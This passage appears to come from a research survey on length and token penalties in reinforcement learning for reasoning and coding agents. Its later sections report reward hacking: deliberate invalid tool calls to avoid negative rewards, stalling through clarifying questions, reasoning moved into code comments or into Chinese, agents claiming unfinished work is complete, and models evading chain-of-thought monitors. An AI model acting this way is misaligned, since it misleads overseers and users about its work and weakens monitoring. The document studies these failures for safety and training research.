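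A curve takes more work to produce than a single score, because the developer has to run each agent at several effort levels or train it with several different penalties for token use. Two agents' curves can cross, so one is better for small budgets and the other for large ones. A leaderboard based on a single score would hide this. The usual curve leaves out quality, since its vertical axis shows only how often the code passes its tests. Plotting the share of patches that maintainers would merge would include quality, but someone would have to review the patches at every point on the curve.

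## Does pressure to use fewer tokens lower accuracy?

Pressure to use fewer tokens can lower accuracy, even severely. But some developers have cut token use with no visible loss of accuracy, so the harm seems to depend on how and how strongly developers apply the pressure.

The clearest failures come from a small maths model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B several times with GRPO and changed only the reward. An answer earned

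**R = c + 0.3 · c · (1 − ℓ/L) − β · (1 − c) · (1 − ℓ/L)**

plus a fixed amount for correct formatting. Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, and L is the maximum length, 8,192 tokens. A correct answer could therefore earn up to 0.3 extra for being short. The weight β controls how much length matters for wrong answers.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and the average number of tokens per answer:

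| Training step | β = 0, run 1 | β = 0, run 2 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

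With β at only 0.01, accuracy ended at 65.8%. Setting β to 0, so that length mattered only for correct answers, didn't reliably prevent a drop in accuracy. Two such runs differed only in their random seed, but one finished at 84.4% and the other fell to 59.6%.

In all five runs, token use fell a lot before accuracy fell much. Accuracy was at least 86.2% at every checkpoint where answers averaged more than 2,500 tokens, and at most 83.8% at every checkpoint where they averaged fewer than 2,000. The model could apparently drop about half its reasoning on these problems without losing much accuracy, but the reward continued to favor shorter answers beyond that point.

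Even in the run that avoided collapse, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87.8% to 84.4% in the last 200 steps. Most of the damage showed up only on harder problems. The model solved 33.2% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 55.3% before training. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, another competition, its score fell from nine to three.

### Why the answers kept getting shorter

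Lee and colleagues describe two ways that training can collapse. One can happen when longer wrong answers get less reward than shorter ones. Each group that contains both right and wrong answers then pushes the model slightly towards shorter reasoning, and these small pushes add up. When every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, so length determines the whole update.

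They claim that in such a group the advantages can grow without limit as the answers approach the same length. This is a mistake. In a group of G answers, the advantages sum to 0 and their squares sum to G. If one advantage is a, the other G − 1 must sum to −a, and their squares must add up to at least a²/(G − 1). Therefore

**a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives |a| ≤ √(G − 1)**

For the groups of 16 in this study, an advantage can be no larger in size than about 3.87. The paper's proof uses a group of two, where each advantage is either +1 or −1. The proof shrinks the spread of the lengths to zero while holding the difference between them fixed, which is impossible because the spread of two lengths is half their difference.

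The real harm comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which can turn a trivial difference in reward into a full-size update. Cursor dropped the division for this reason. Suppose that all 16 answers in a group are wrong, that 15 have 3,000 tokens each and one has 2,900, and that shorter wrong answers earn slightly more. GRPO's formula gives the shorter answer an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26, the same as if one answer had been right and 15 wrong. β cancels out, which could explain why a weight of 0.01 does as much damage as one of 0.10. Training software often adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which dampens the very smallest differences.

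This explanation may not apply to the experiment, because it assumes a different reward from the one Lee and colleagues print. In the printed formula, a wrong answer loses β · (1 − ℓ/L), so a longer wrong answer loses less. That would encourage long wrong answers, while the penalty of βℓ assumed in their analysis would discourage them. Either the printed formula has a sign error, or something else caused the collapse.

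The other route to collapse, through correct answers, doesn't require that assumption. When all 16 answers are correct, the brevity bonus alone determines the update, and its weight cancels in the same way. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, about 44% of its groups will be entirely correct. All-wrong groups are much rarer, making up about 3% even on a problem the model solves only 20% of the time. The brevity bonus was present in all five runs, so it may have caused most of the harm.

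The evidence against β is also weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues trained only one model at each positive value of β. If half of all runs collapsed regardless of β, three runs would all collapse by chance one time in eight. They also tested GRPO-LEAD, a published method whose reward, as they print it, is −1 for every wrong answer regardless of length, yet its accuracy fell to 55.8%. Limiting the bonus to correct answers is still sensible because it removes any reward for failing quickly, but these experiments don't show that it is the main safeguard.

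### A bonus that adjusts itself

Lee and colleagues propose a reward called ACOER that reduces the pressure as the model changes. A correct answer earns

**R = 1 + α · log(1 + 5(1 − ℓ/B)) / log 6**

and a wrong answer earns nothing for its length. Three features are meant to prevent the answers from becoming too short.

- The budget B is 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens, so it shrinks as the model becomes more concise.
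- The curve gives less for each further cut. Reducing an answer from B tokens to half of B earns 70% of the bonus, and removing the rest would earn only the other 30%.
- The weight α starts at 0.02 and rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds. If accuracy drops by more than two points over 100 steps, α falls by 5% at a time.

With this reward, the model kept 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 while its answers shrank by 62%, to 2,134 tokens. It used 79% fewer tokens on the easiest problems and 53% fewer on the hardest. Accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, but this drop may be chance, because accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1% on MATH-Hard, a separate set of 1,324 difficult problems.

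ACOER's adjustable weight, α, may contribute less to its results than Lee and colleagues suggest. When every answer in a group is correct, α cancels out, so lowering it doesn't reduce the pressure to use fewer tokens. The printed formula is also undefined for a correct answer more than 2% longer than the recent average, because it would require the logarithm of a negative number. The training code presumably caps the length or the score, and the choice of cap could affect the results. ACOER was stable in the reported run, but the study used one small model and few random seeds.

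### When shorter answers are more accurate

Using fewer tokens can sometimes improve accuracy, because longer reasoning doesn't always help. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of three small models with different length penalties and penalty strengths. Accuracy often rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, one model solved 24.7% of the problems with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while a version trained without a penalty solved 19.5% with more than 12,000. They found a similar peak when they trained a model to write short programs, but they didn't train agents that work on a codebase.

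To explain the peak in accuracy, they sampled each model many times on the same problem. As answers got longer, the most common answer was right more often, but a larger share of the individual answers differed from it. A single answer from a longer-reasoning model can therefore be less accurate on average, even though a majority vote would be more accurate. The peak also depends on problem difficulty. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the maths sets, two of the models kept improving up to the longest lengths tested.

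*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy "collapses sharply" once answers become shorter than the model needs. Lee and colleagues saw the same sort of sudden failure.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that much of the loss comes from poor training methods and not from the penalty. At the chip maker NVIDIA, they gave zero reward to any answer that exceeded a fixed length, such as 4,000 tokens. At the start, almost half the problems produced 16 answers that all scored zero, so the model learned nothing from them. They made three changes:

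- dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group
- allowing larger updates for unlikely words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning
- replacing groups in which every answer earned the same reward.

With all three changes, a 7-billion-parameter model recovered its original accuracy with answers over 70% shorter. Batch-wise division alone raised accuracy by about three points over ordinary GRPO at a similar length, which supports the view that GRPO's normalization causes some of the accuracy loss. The fixed limit may also help, because an answer that meets it earns no extra reward for being shorter.

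The measured effect of shortening answers can also depend on the evaluation's token limit. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, penalized low-confidence stretches of correct answers that exceeded a length limit. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 61.9% to 68.3% on four maths benchmarks while using 63% fewer tokens, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 59.6% to 55.9% while using 58% fewer. The evaluation stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens. Before this training, the larger model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME, so many of its answers were probably cut off. Some of its improvement may come from finishing more answers within the limit.

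### HERO's rules for putting success first

Maths models don't have to open files or run tests, so a coding agent could lose accuracy in ways that wouldn't show up in these experiments. Li and colleagues tested directly for such losses with HERO, which adds separate advantages for success and efficiency, as described earlier, after multiplying the efficiency advantage by a weight w.

1. **Compare rollouts with the same outcome.** The program finds the median token use, B, of the group's successful rollouts, and separately of its failed ones. A rollout that used c tokens scores **u = 1 − tanh(max(c/B − 1, 0))**, where tanh squeezes any positive number into the range from 0 to 1. The program then standardizes these scores across the group.
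2. **Penalize suspicious turns.** The program finds the 20% of turns in which the model was most certain of the tokens it was writing, measured by low entropy. It gives each of these turns a penalty of up to 0.76, which is largest for the most certain.
3. **Set the weight by the group's success rate.** If p is the share of rollouts that solved the task, then **w = 0.3 · (p − 0.6)/0.4**. The program sets w to zero when p is 0.6 or less.
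4. **Apply the sign rule.** The program raises any negative total for a success to zero, and lowers any positive total for a failure to zero.

Every rollout that uses the median number of tokens or fewer gets an efficiency score of 1, so the shortest attempt has no advantage over a typical one. A rollout that uses twice the median scores 0.24. The score compares successful rollouts only with each other. Failed rollouts tend to use more tokens, so a single threshold for all rollouts would partly reward success a second time instead of penalizing waste.

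The turn penalty targets low-entropy turns because Li and colleagues found that, in their rollouts, these turns were more likely to repeat the previous tool call, continue a long stretch of reading without acting, or cause a tool error. An agent may be very certain of its next command because it has just tried the same one. But certainty can also be justified, so low entropy is only an indirect sign of waste. Penalizing a larger share of turns lowered the resolve rate.

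The table shows how the weight changes with the number of successes in a group of 16. The last column is a successful rollout's advantage before the efficiency term.

| Successful rollouts | Weight on efficiency, w | Advantage for success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 12 | 0.11 | +0.58 |
| 15 | 0.25 | +0.26 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0 |

When 12 or fewer of the 16 attempts succeed, the weight is so small that even the most wasteful success keeps a positive advantage. The sign rule therefore matters mainly when nearly every attempt succeeds. If all 16 succeed, training reinforces the more efficient ones and neither reinforces nor discourages the wasteful ones.

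This arrangement can correct itself. If the agent becomes too brief to solve a task reliably, p falls, and below 0.6 the pressure to save tokens on that task disappears. The linear brevity bonus that Lee and colleagues tested has no such cutoff.

### What HERO achieved

Each pair of figures below gives the resolve rate and the tokens per task for one of the three sizes of Qwen3.5:

| Model and benchmark | No training | GRPO with tests only | HERO |
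|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Verified | 32.8%, 4.5M | 37.4%, 6.8M | 40.0%, 4.5M |
| 9B, Verified | 45.0%, 4.5M | 47.0%, 5.9M | 49.2%, 3.5M |
| 35B, Verified | 57.2%, 2.9M | 59.2%, 5.2M | 60.6%, 2.7M |
| 4B, Multilingual | 20.0%, 4.0M | 22.0%, 7.6M | 24.3%, 4.5M |
| 9B, Multilingual | 29.3%, 4.3M | 31.0%, 6.0M | 34.0%, 4.1M |
| 35B, Multilingual | 40.3%, 3.2M | 43.0%, 5.4M | 45.0%, 2.9M |

HERO solved more tasks than test-only training in all six comparisons and used far fewer tokens. The gains were small, from 1.4 to 3.0 points, but their consistency makes chance a less likely explanation. The 4B model also kept its advantage when Li and colleagues ran it in a different agent program, mini-SWE-agent.

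HERO saved few or no tokens compared with the untrained models. It mostly prevented the growth in token use that test-only training causes, so users got a better agent for about the same money. The 4B agent, for example, cost about as much per task as it had before training.

Removing parts of the method shows how much the priority rules matter. These figures are for the 4B model on SWE-bench Verified:

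| Version | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.0% | 4.5M |
| Without the sign rule | 37.8% | 4.1M |
| Without the weight based on group success | 36.0% | 3.8M |
| Without either | 29.2% | 2.1M |
| With one token threshold for successes and failures | 38.2% | 5.9M |
| Without the penalty on certain turns | 37.8% | 4.9M |

Without either priority rule, the agent used less than half as many tokens as the untrained model, but its accuracy was 3.6 points lower. With both rules and the same pressure to save tokens, its accuracy was 7.2 points higher than the untrained model's. Each rule gives some protection by itself, since removing only one lowers accuracy by two to four points.

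How well the turn penalty works seems to depend on which turns it penalizes. When Li and colleagues penalized a random 20% of turns instead, the agent solved 36.8% of the tasks using 5.4 million tokens. When they penalized the least certain turns, it solved 36.0% using 6.0 million tokens, which suggests that those turns contain useful work.

Li and colleagues also trained the 4B model with four existing methods:

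| Method | Verified | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette's length penalty | 37.4%, 6.4M | 21.3%, 6.8M |
| SlimSearcher, designed for web-search agents | 37.6%, 6.3M | 21.0%, 6.4M |
| LASER, with a threshold of 8,192 output tokens | 33.2%, 3.4M | 21.7%, 4.8M |
| OTC-GRPO, which encourages fewer tool calls | 32.4%, 4.0M | 17.0%, 3.2M |

On SWE-bench Verified, the first two methods in the table solved about as many tasks as test-only training but saved few tokens. LASER and OTC-GRPO saved many more tokens but lost nearly all the improvement from test-only training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, OTC-GRPO scored three points below the untrained model.

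This comparison probably overstates HERO's advantage. Three of the rivals used settings from their original papers, which covered other kinds of task, while Li and colleagues tested HERO's settings on SWE-bench Verified. Still, a developer who applied one of these penalties from maths or web search unchanged to a coding agent could expect similar results.

Stopping an agent early also lowers accuracy. The turn limit that Li and colleagues tried reduced the untrained 4B model's running cost by about 30% but lowered its resolve rate by almost four points. The limit applies the same cutoff to every rollout, however close the agent is to a solution.

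### Evidence from other coding models

Cognition reports that a length penalty did not noticeably lower accuracy in a commercial model. Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing SWE 1.6* that an earlier preview overthought simple tasks, called tools one at a time and sometimes repeated the same reasoning in a loop. They added a length penalty, among other changes, and the released model did these things less. When they compared training with and without the penalty, the solve rate stayed similar while the number of turns stayed flat.

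This result is encouraging because the agent worked on realistic tasks over many turns. But Cognition is reporting on its own product, and the announcement omits the penalty's formula and strength and doesn't define how large a difference still counts as "similar". The preview's behavior also suggests it had a lot of obvious waste to remove.

Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, penalized agents for long individual responses and for tool errors, whether or not the rollout succeeded. The length penalty reached its maximum for any response over 2,048 tokens, and a cap limited the combined effect of both penalties on a turn. Agents trained with the full method solved more training tasks than the baselines. It isn't clear how much the length penalty helped, because the method also changed several other parts of the training and the published measure is success on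 training tasks. But the runs didn't collapse, which suggests that training can sometimes remain stable with a small, capped length penalty on failed rollouts.

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a penalty can help at first and then go too far. The study trained a model called Arbiter to judge programs written for programming contests. Arbiter reads the problem and a candidate program, runs its own tests, and decides whether the program is correct. If it decides the program is faulty, it must produce an input that makes the program fail. "Success" here means the share of faulty programs that Arbiter breaks with a valid input.

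Without a length penalty, Arbiter's median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens over 50 training steps. The share of rollouts that the training program had to abandon, nearly all because they ran out of time, rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. Deng and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.6 from a rollout's reward when it met three conditions:

- It had earned at least 0.9 out of about 1.
- It was longer than three quarters of the group's best-scoring rollouts.
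- At least a quarter of the group shared the best score.

These conditions spare failed attempts and rare successes. For a faulty program, even a penalized success still earns more than an attempt that finds no breaking input. Yet when the penalty applied at every step, it eventually went with worse results:

| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Median response length | 17,200 tokens | 12,900 tokens |
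| Median number of turns | 10 | 7 |
| Faulty programs broken | 62.3% | 59.1% |

Attempt length had already fallen from 25,900 tokens to 17,200 by the time success peaked. By then, the length penalty had removed most of the time-outs, and further cuts seem to have removed useful testing. Success then fell by only about three points, and some of that decline could come from continued training rather than from the penalty. Deng and colleagues responded by alternating phases with and without the penalty.

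### Where the harmless cases differ

Rewarding successes more than failures isn't enough to protect accuracy. Arbiter's penalty and the brevity bonus for correct answers both do this, but a model can still learn to shorten its attempts until fewer of them succeed. For example, an agent that skips its final test run may still succeed nine times out of ten, and each success earns extra reward for using fewer tokens. The failures make the agent less likely to skip the test, but a large enough bonus can outweigh them.

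The safer methods also stop rewarding further token cuts at some point. HERO gives no additional credit for going below the median and removes the pressure when too many attempts fail. FrogNano's free allowance removes the incentive to cut further once a rollout is short enough. Arbiter's rule limits the pressure less. Its threshold falls as successful responses get shorter, and its penalty still applies when only a quarter of the group shares the top score, a success rate at which HERO would already have removed the pressure.

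The effect of a token penalty also depends on how long the model's outputs are at the start. The penalty can cut waste from a model that loops or rereads files, but once the model is concise, there may be little left to cut except necessary work. This could explain why the same penalty helps early in training and hurts later. It also makes a single before-and-after comparison unreliable, because the penalty can look harmless if training stops before the damage appears. Lee and colleagues' runs that later collapsed still looked fine at step 400.

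Developers need to check accuracy throughout training and separately for hard tasks. Average accuracy can hide a loss on hard tasks if the agent improves on easy ones. HERO's published resolve rates combine all difficulties, so they don't rule out such a loss.

### Quality that the resolve rate can't detect

A token penalty could make code worse even if it leaves the resolve rate unchanged. Li et al. and Ruan et al. judge patches by tests, and Choudhury et al. report only a solve rate in their comparison. None of these comparisons shows whether a reviewer would find the code from shorter rollouts less readable or the tests less useful.

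In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received a message whenever they changed a function that exceeded a complexity limit. This significantly reduced the concentration of complexity in a few functions, without affecting the code's results on held-out tests. If agents can improve the structure of their code without changing its test results, a length penalty could also make the structure worse without anyone noticing.

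Good code may take more tokens to produce. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) reports that prompts asking agents for better code made the code less verbose at first, but also raised the cost of each stage of a task by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 points. The comparison involves prompts, not training, but it suggests how penalizing token use could reduce code quality.

The main risk of penalizing total tokens is probably that the agent will skip useful turns, rather than that it will write shorter functions. For HERO's 4B agent, input made up 99.4% of all tokens, and an average turn processed about 69,000 tokens. If the agent spends one more turn reading the project's style guide or adding a test, it processes the whole history again. The penalty therefore discourages taking the extra turn much more than it discourages writing a few hundred tokens in it. When the project's tests would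 pass either way, nothing in the reward offsets the penalty for the extra turn.

The opposite effect is also possible, because an agent that makes fewer exploratory edits may leave fewer unnecessary changes for a reviewer to read. The resolve rate can't show which effect is larger.

No published study appears to have measured code quality independently in agents trained with and without a length penalty. The closest evidence is *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, which found no well-documented study that used a quality reward model in reinforcement learning and then independently measured readability or maintainability. It also warns that code length affects many quality measures, including comment density and complexity. A shorter program could therefore score better without being easier to maintain.

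A direct test would be to train two agents that differ only in the length penalty, then have maintainers review the patches that pass the tests without knowing which agent wrote each one. If maintainers would merge 40% of the unpenalized agent's patches, roughly what METR found for passing patches, the study would need about 350 patches from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. That is more than twice as many as the 265 agent patches METR's maintainers reviewed, but the study could reveal a loss that none of the token-saving experiments would detect.

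## Do judges and penalties keep their meaning under training?

A judge model that agrees well with maintainers' opinions before training may agree with them less as training proceeds, because training changes the code the judge has to score. The agent produces more of whatever earns a high score, including kinds of code that nobody used when checking the judge. Token penalties carry a similar risk, because the agent may find a way to lower its token count without working more efficiently.

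### When a proxy becomes hackable

Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking makes this precise. Let J_proxy(π) be the average proxy reward an agent earns when it behaves in way π, and J_true(π) its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if the agent could switch from some behaviour π to another, π′, for which

**J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)**

Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on what the agent is able to do. Here is an invented example with three ways of fixing bugs:

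| Way of working | Judge's average score | Patches maintainers would merge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fixes | 0.60 | 40% |
| Fixes with tests | 0.70 | 50% |
| Fixes with tests and pages of confident comments | 0.80 | 35% |

If the agent can only work in the first two ways, the judge is unhackable, because the score and the merge rate rise together. Once the agent learns to write the comments, it can raise its score while lowering the merge rate, even though the judge hasn't changed. Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies can exist when the agent has a finite set of possible behaviours. Their bleaker result, described earlier, applies when the agent can behave in any way.

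Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two rewards come apart. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. When the optimization consisted of picking the best of many answers, the large model's score roughly followed

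**true score = d(α − βd)**

In this formula, d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, α sets how much the proxy helps at first, and β sets how quickly its errors reduce that benefit as d grows. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Larger proxies trained on more data did better. But the "true" score came from another model, and the task was following general written instructions, not coding.

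Testing a judge on finished work can't reveal this kind of decline. When Qwen tested its codebase evaluator with Claude Opus 4.7, projects that scored at least 7 averaged 0.572 on the original tests and those that scored at least 9 averaged 0.652, so higher scores did indicate better code. But these were existing projects, so no agent had yet adapted to the evaluator's scores.

### Longer code for a judge that reads it

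Qwen trained models to build web pages and compared three judges as the reward: two static ones, which don't operate the page, and the one that clicks through it in a browser. The model adapted to the static judges by writing more and more CSS, which controls a page's appearance, and JavaScript, which controls its behaviour. With the browser-based judge, code length stayed stable and the model scored higher on the test set.

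Extra code for menus and animations probably looks like extra features to a judge that can't try them, even if none of it works. A length penalty might have stopped the code from growing, but the judge would still have preferred code that only looked complete.

Qwen says the browser-based judge is harder to exploit because the reward is based on what the page does when it runs. But that judge also receives the source code, so it could still favour longer code to some extent. The higher test scores are weaker evidence if the same judge produced them, since the model was trained to score well with it. The stable length is stronger evidence because measuring it doesn't require a judge.

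Simple quality measures have the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to split code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity metric. Each function looks simple, but a reader has to jump between ten of them to follow one calculation.

Even a reward for good working habits can teach an agent to repeat a useful action without finishing the work. In *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, a Stanford student project, Wheeler and Lofwall trained a tiny controller to choose each step for a code-writing model whose weights stayed fixed. With a hand-designed reward for intermediate steps, the controller solved none of the held-out problems in any of five runs. It used 31% of its actions to run tests, compared with 8% for a controller trained on a reward that took cost into account, and it chose to stop far less often.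 The set-up is much simpler than a real coding agent.

### Composer 2's side effects

While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed that the model sometimes started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool but the terminal. Tests can't detect either habit, because comments don't change what the code does and tests don't check how the agent made its edits. Cursor gives both as examples of behaviour that led it to add rewards during training.

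Cursor doesn't say what caused these habits. The length penalty is an obvious possible cause, since an agent might move its reasoning into comments to use fewer thinking tokens. But the penalty also counts the tokens in tool calls, including those that write edits, so moving the reasoning would lower the penalty only if thinking tokens had a higher weight. Cursor hasn't published the weights. The agent might also use the terminal to make fewer tool calls, because one command can read several files. Another possible cause of the comments is that Composer 2 summarizes its history when a rollout gets long, and a comment left in a file would survive the summary.

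Each correction to the reward is a new proxy for what the developers want. A penalty on long comments may stop the agent from leaving its reasoning in the code, but it may also discourage a comment that a future maintainer needs. The developers therefore have to keep checking the agent's code after they add the penalty.

### Gaming live feedback

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer gamed the rewards that Cursor derives from live use. The first exploited a rule that Cursor originally used to discard any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

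Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. If the agent has a 30% chance of success, attempting the task earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Breaking the call therefore earns more whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples.

Together AI excludes rollouts that hit a time or step limit, which could leave a similar gap because an agent that is likely to fail can avoid the penalty by running until it hits the limit. Cursor cites one study in which excluding overlong rollouts made outputs grow too quickly, which fits this explanation. Cursor found no benefit from the exclusion in its own small-scale tests and doesn't use it.

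Composer also learned to game its live reward by putting off risky edits and asking the user to clarify the request instead. Part of that reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are often appropriate, but the reward never penalized asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

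Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with in live training because real users want their work done and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score. This is a good argument when the harm is obvious to the user, such as when an agent keeps asking questions and never edits anything. It is weaker for defects that users overlook, such as those that most participants missed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Cursor caught the excessive questions through its own monitoring, so that case doesn't show that user complaints would have been enough.

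### Bad ways to save tokens

An agent can reduce a token penalty by stopping early, skipping checks, or moving work to where tokens aren't counted. Researchers have observed some of these behaviours but have rarely traced them to a penalty.

| Behaviour | Have researchers observed it? | Have they traced it to a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping before the work is finished | Yes, in nine leading models | No |
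| Skipping useful checks | Only indirectly | Partly |
| Moving work to where it isn't counted | Yes, in reasoning models | Yes, for a penalty on word count |
| Passing work to helper agents whose tokens don't count | No published case found | No |

The best data on agents stopping early come from Zeng and colleagues' chained tasks. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. The models ran at the highest effort setting available.

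A token penalty could teach an agent to do this, but the study didn't examine how developers had trained these models. The agents may instead have misjudged their work. When a model passed a step in some attempts and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long.

The closest evidence that agents skip checks is that Arbiter's success dropped late in training under its length penalty, but nobody has published a count of the checks that disappeared.

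The clearest case of moving work to where a penalty doesn't count it comes from a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in that study, trained with a penalty on word count, learned to game it by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple counter can treat a whole sentence as one word. Counting tokens instead would prevent this. FrogNano may be a milder case, since it took a growing number of steps, which its penalty didn't count.

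### Shorter reasoning and oversight

Moving or shortening the reasoning matters for safety as well as cost. Many models write a chain of thought before they act, and developers use other models to monitor it for unwanted behaviour, such as a plan to cheat on the tests. A length penalty may train the model to leave out the text that a monitor needs.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by training each of three open models on competition maths problems under three kinds of pressure: a hard limit on length, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. They then measured two properties of the reasoning.

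- **Faithfulness** is how much the reasoning helps another model predict the first model's answers to related questions. If the predictor is right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 70% with it, the reasoning has closed a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction, so the score is 25%.
- **Monitorability** is how well a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell whether a misleading cue changed the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1.

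Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models' answers became less consistent. Before training, one model based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on patients' glucose levels. After training, its reasoning still named glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose levels, and its faithfulness score on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. In another setting, however, the reasoning became 65% shorter and faithfulness rose slightly.

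Monitorability declined less. When the cue was the user's own opinion, the score never fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. When the cue was a misleading remark in a medical question, most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2 under the tightest length budget. When one model's answers matched the cue, the monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored it 40% of the time, up from 6% before training. The losses depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how long the reasoning was.

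*Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* (2026) is less reassuring. It reports that training with length penalties sharply shortened the reasoning of two sizes of Qwen3 and preserved most of their accuracy. Misleading hints still influenced the answers about as much as before, but a monitor found less evidence of that influence. A developer who measured only accuracy and token use would have missed this change.

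The conflict is unavoidable in some tasks. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a model that had to track coin flips. Under a length penalty, the model adopted abbreviations that made the subject of its reasoning ambiguous.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. A judge model rated how complete and readable its reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its own output easier to predict. This recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The ratings measure how much of the reasoning is visible,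 so a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean the model is hiding misbehaviour.

None of these experiments applied a length penalty to a coding agent working over many turns. Such an agent also leaves a record of commands and edits, which a monitor can read even if the reasoning is short. Qwen's behaviour monitor relies on that record.

Rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor may do more harm than shortening its reasoning does. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to pass visible programming tests while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its reasoning. They picked a version that cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. Their repair method reduced cheating to 26.6% of problems, but the monitor still caught only 37.4% of it. Using a monitor only for observation doesn't put the same pressure on the model to hide its reasoning.

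### GPT-6 Astra

The issue drew wide attention in September 2026, when OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, is less likely to include incriminating information, and evaded monitoring in some tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI says these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

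OpenAI doesn't name length penalties as a cause of the model's lower monitorability. Shorter output is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, reports significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) points instead to the model's design, citing reports that Astra does part of its reasoning through repeated internal computation that never appears in words. OpenAI's chief scientist and several colleagues criticized the original reporting for causing undue alarm.

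Research on smaller looped models also suggests that reasoning length isn't the main factor in monitorability. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that more internal repetition lowered monitorability on three of eight tasks under stress tests, while changes in reasoning length did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability.

### Keeping the reward accurate

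Developers who want to keep judges and penalties in the reward, despite evidence that agents game them, have three main options. They can judge what the code does instead of how it looks, revise the reward as the agent changes, and have people read samples of the agent's work.

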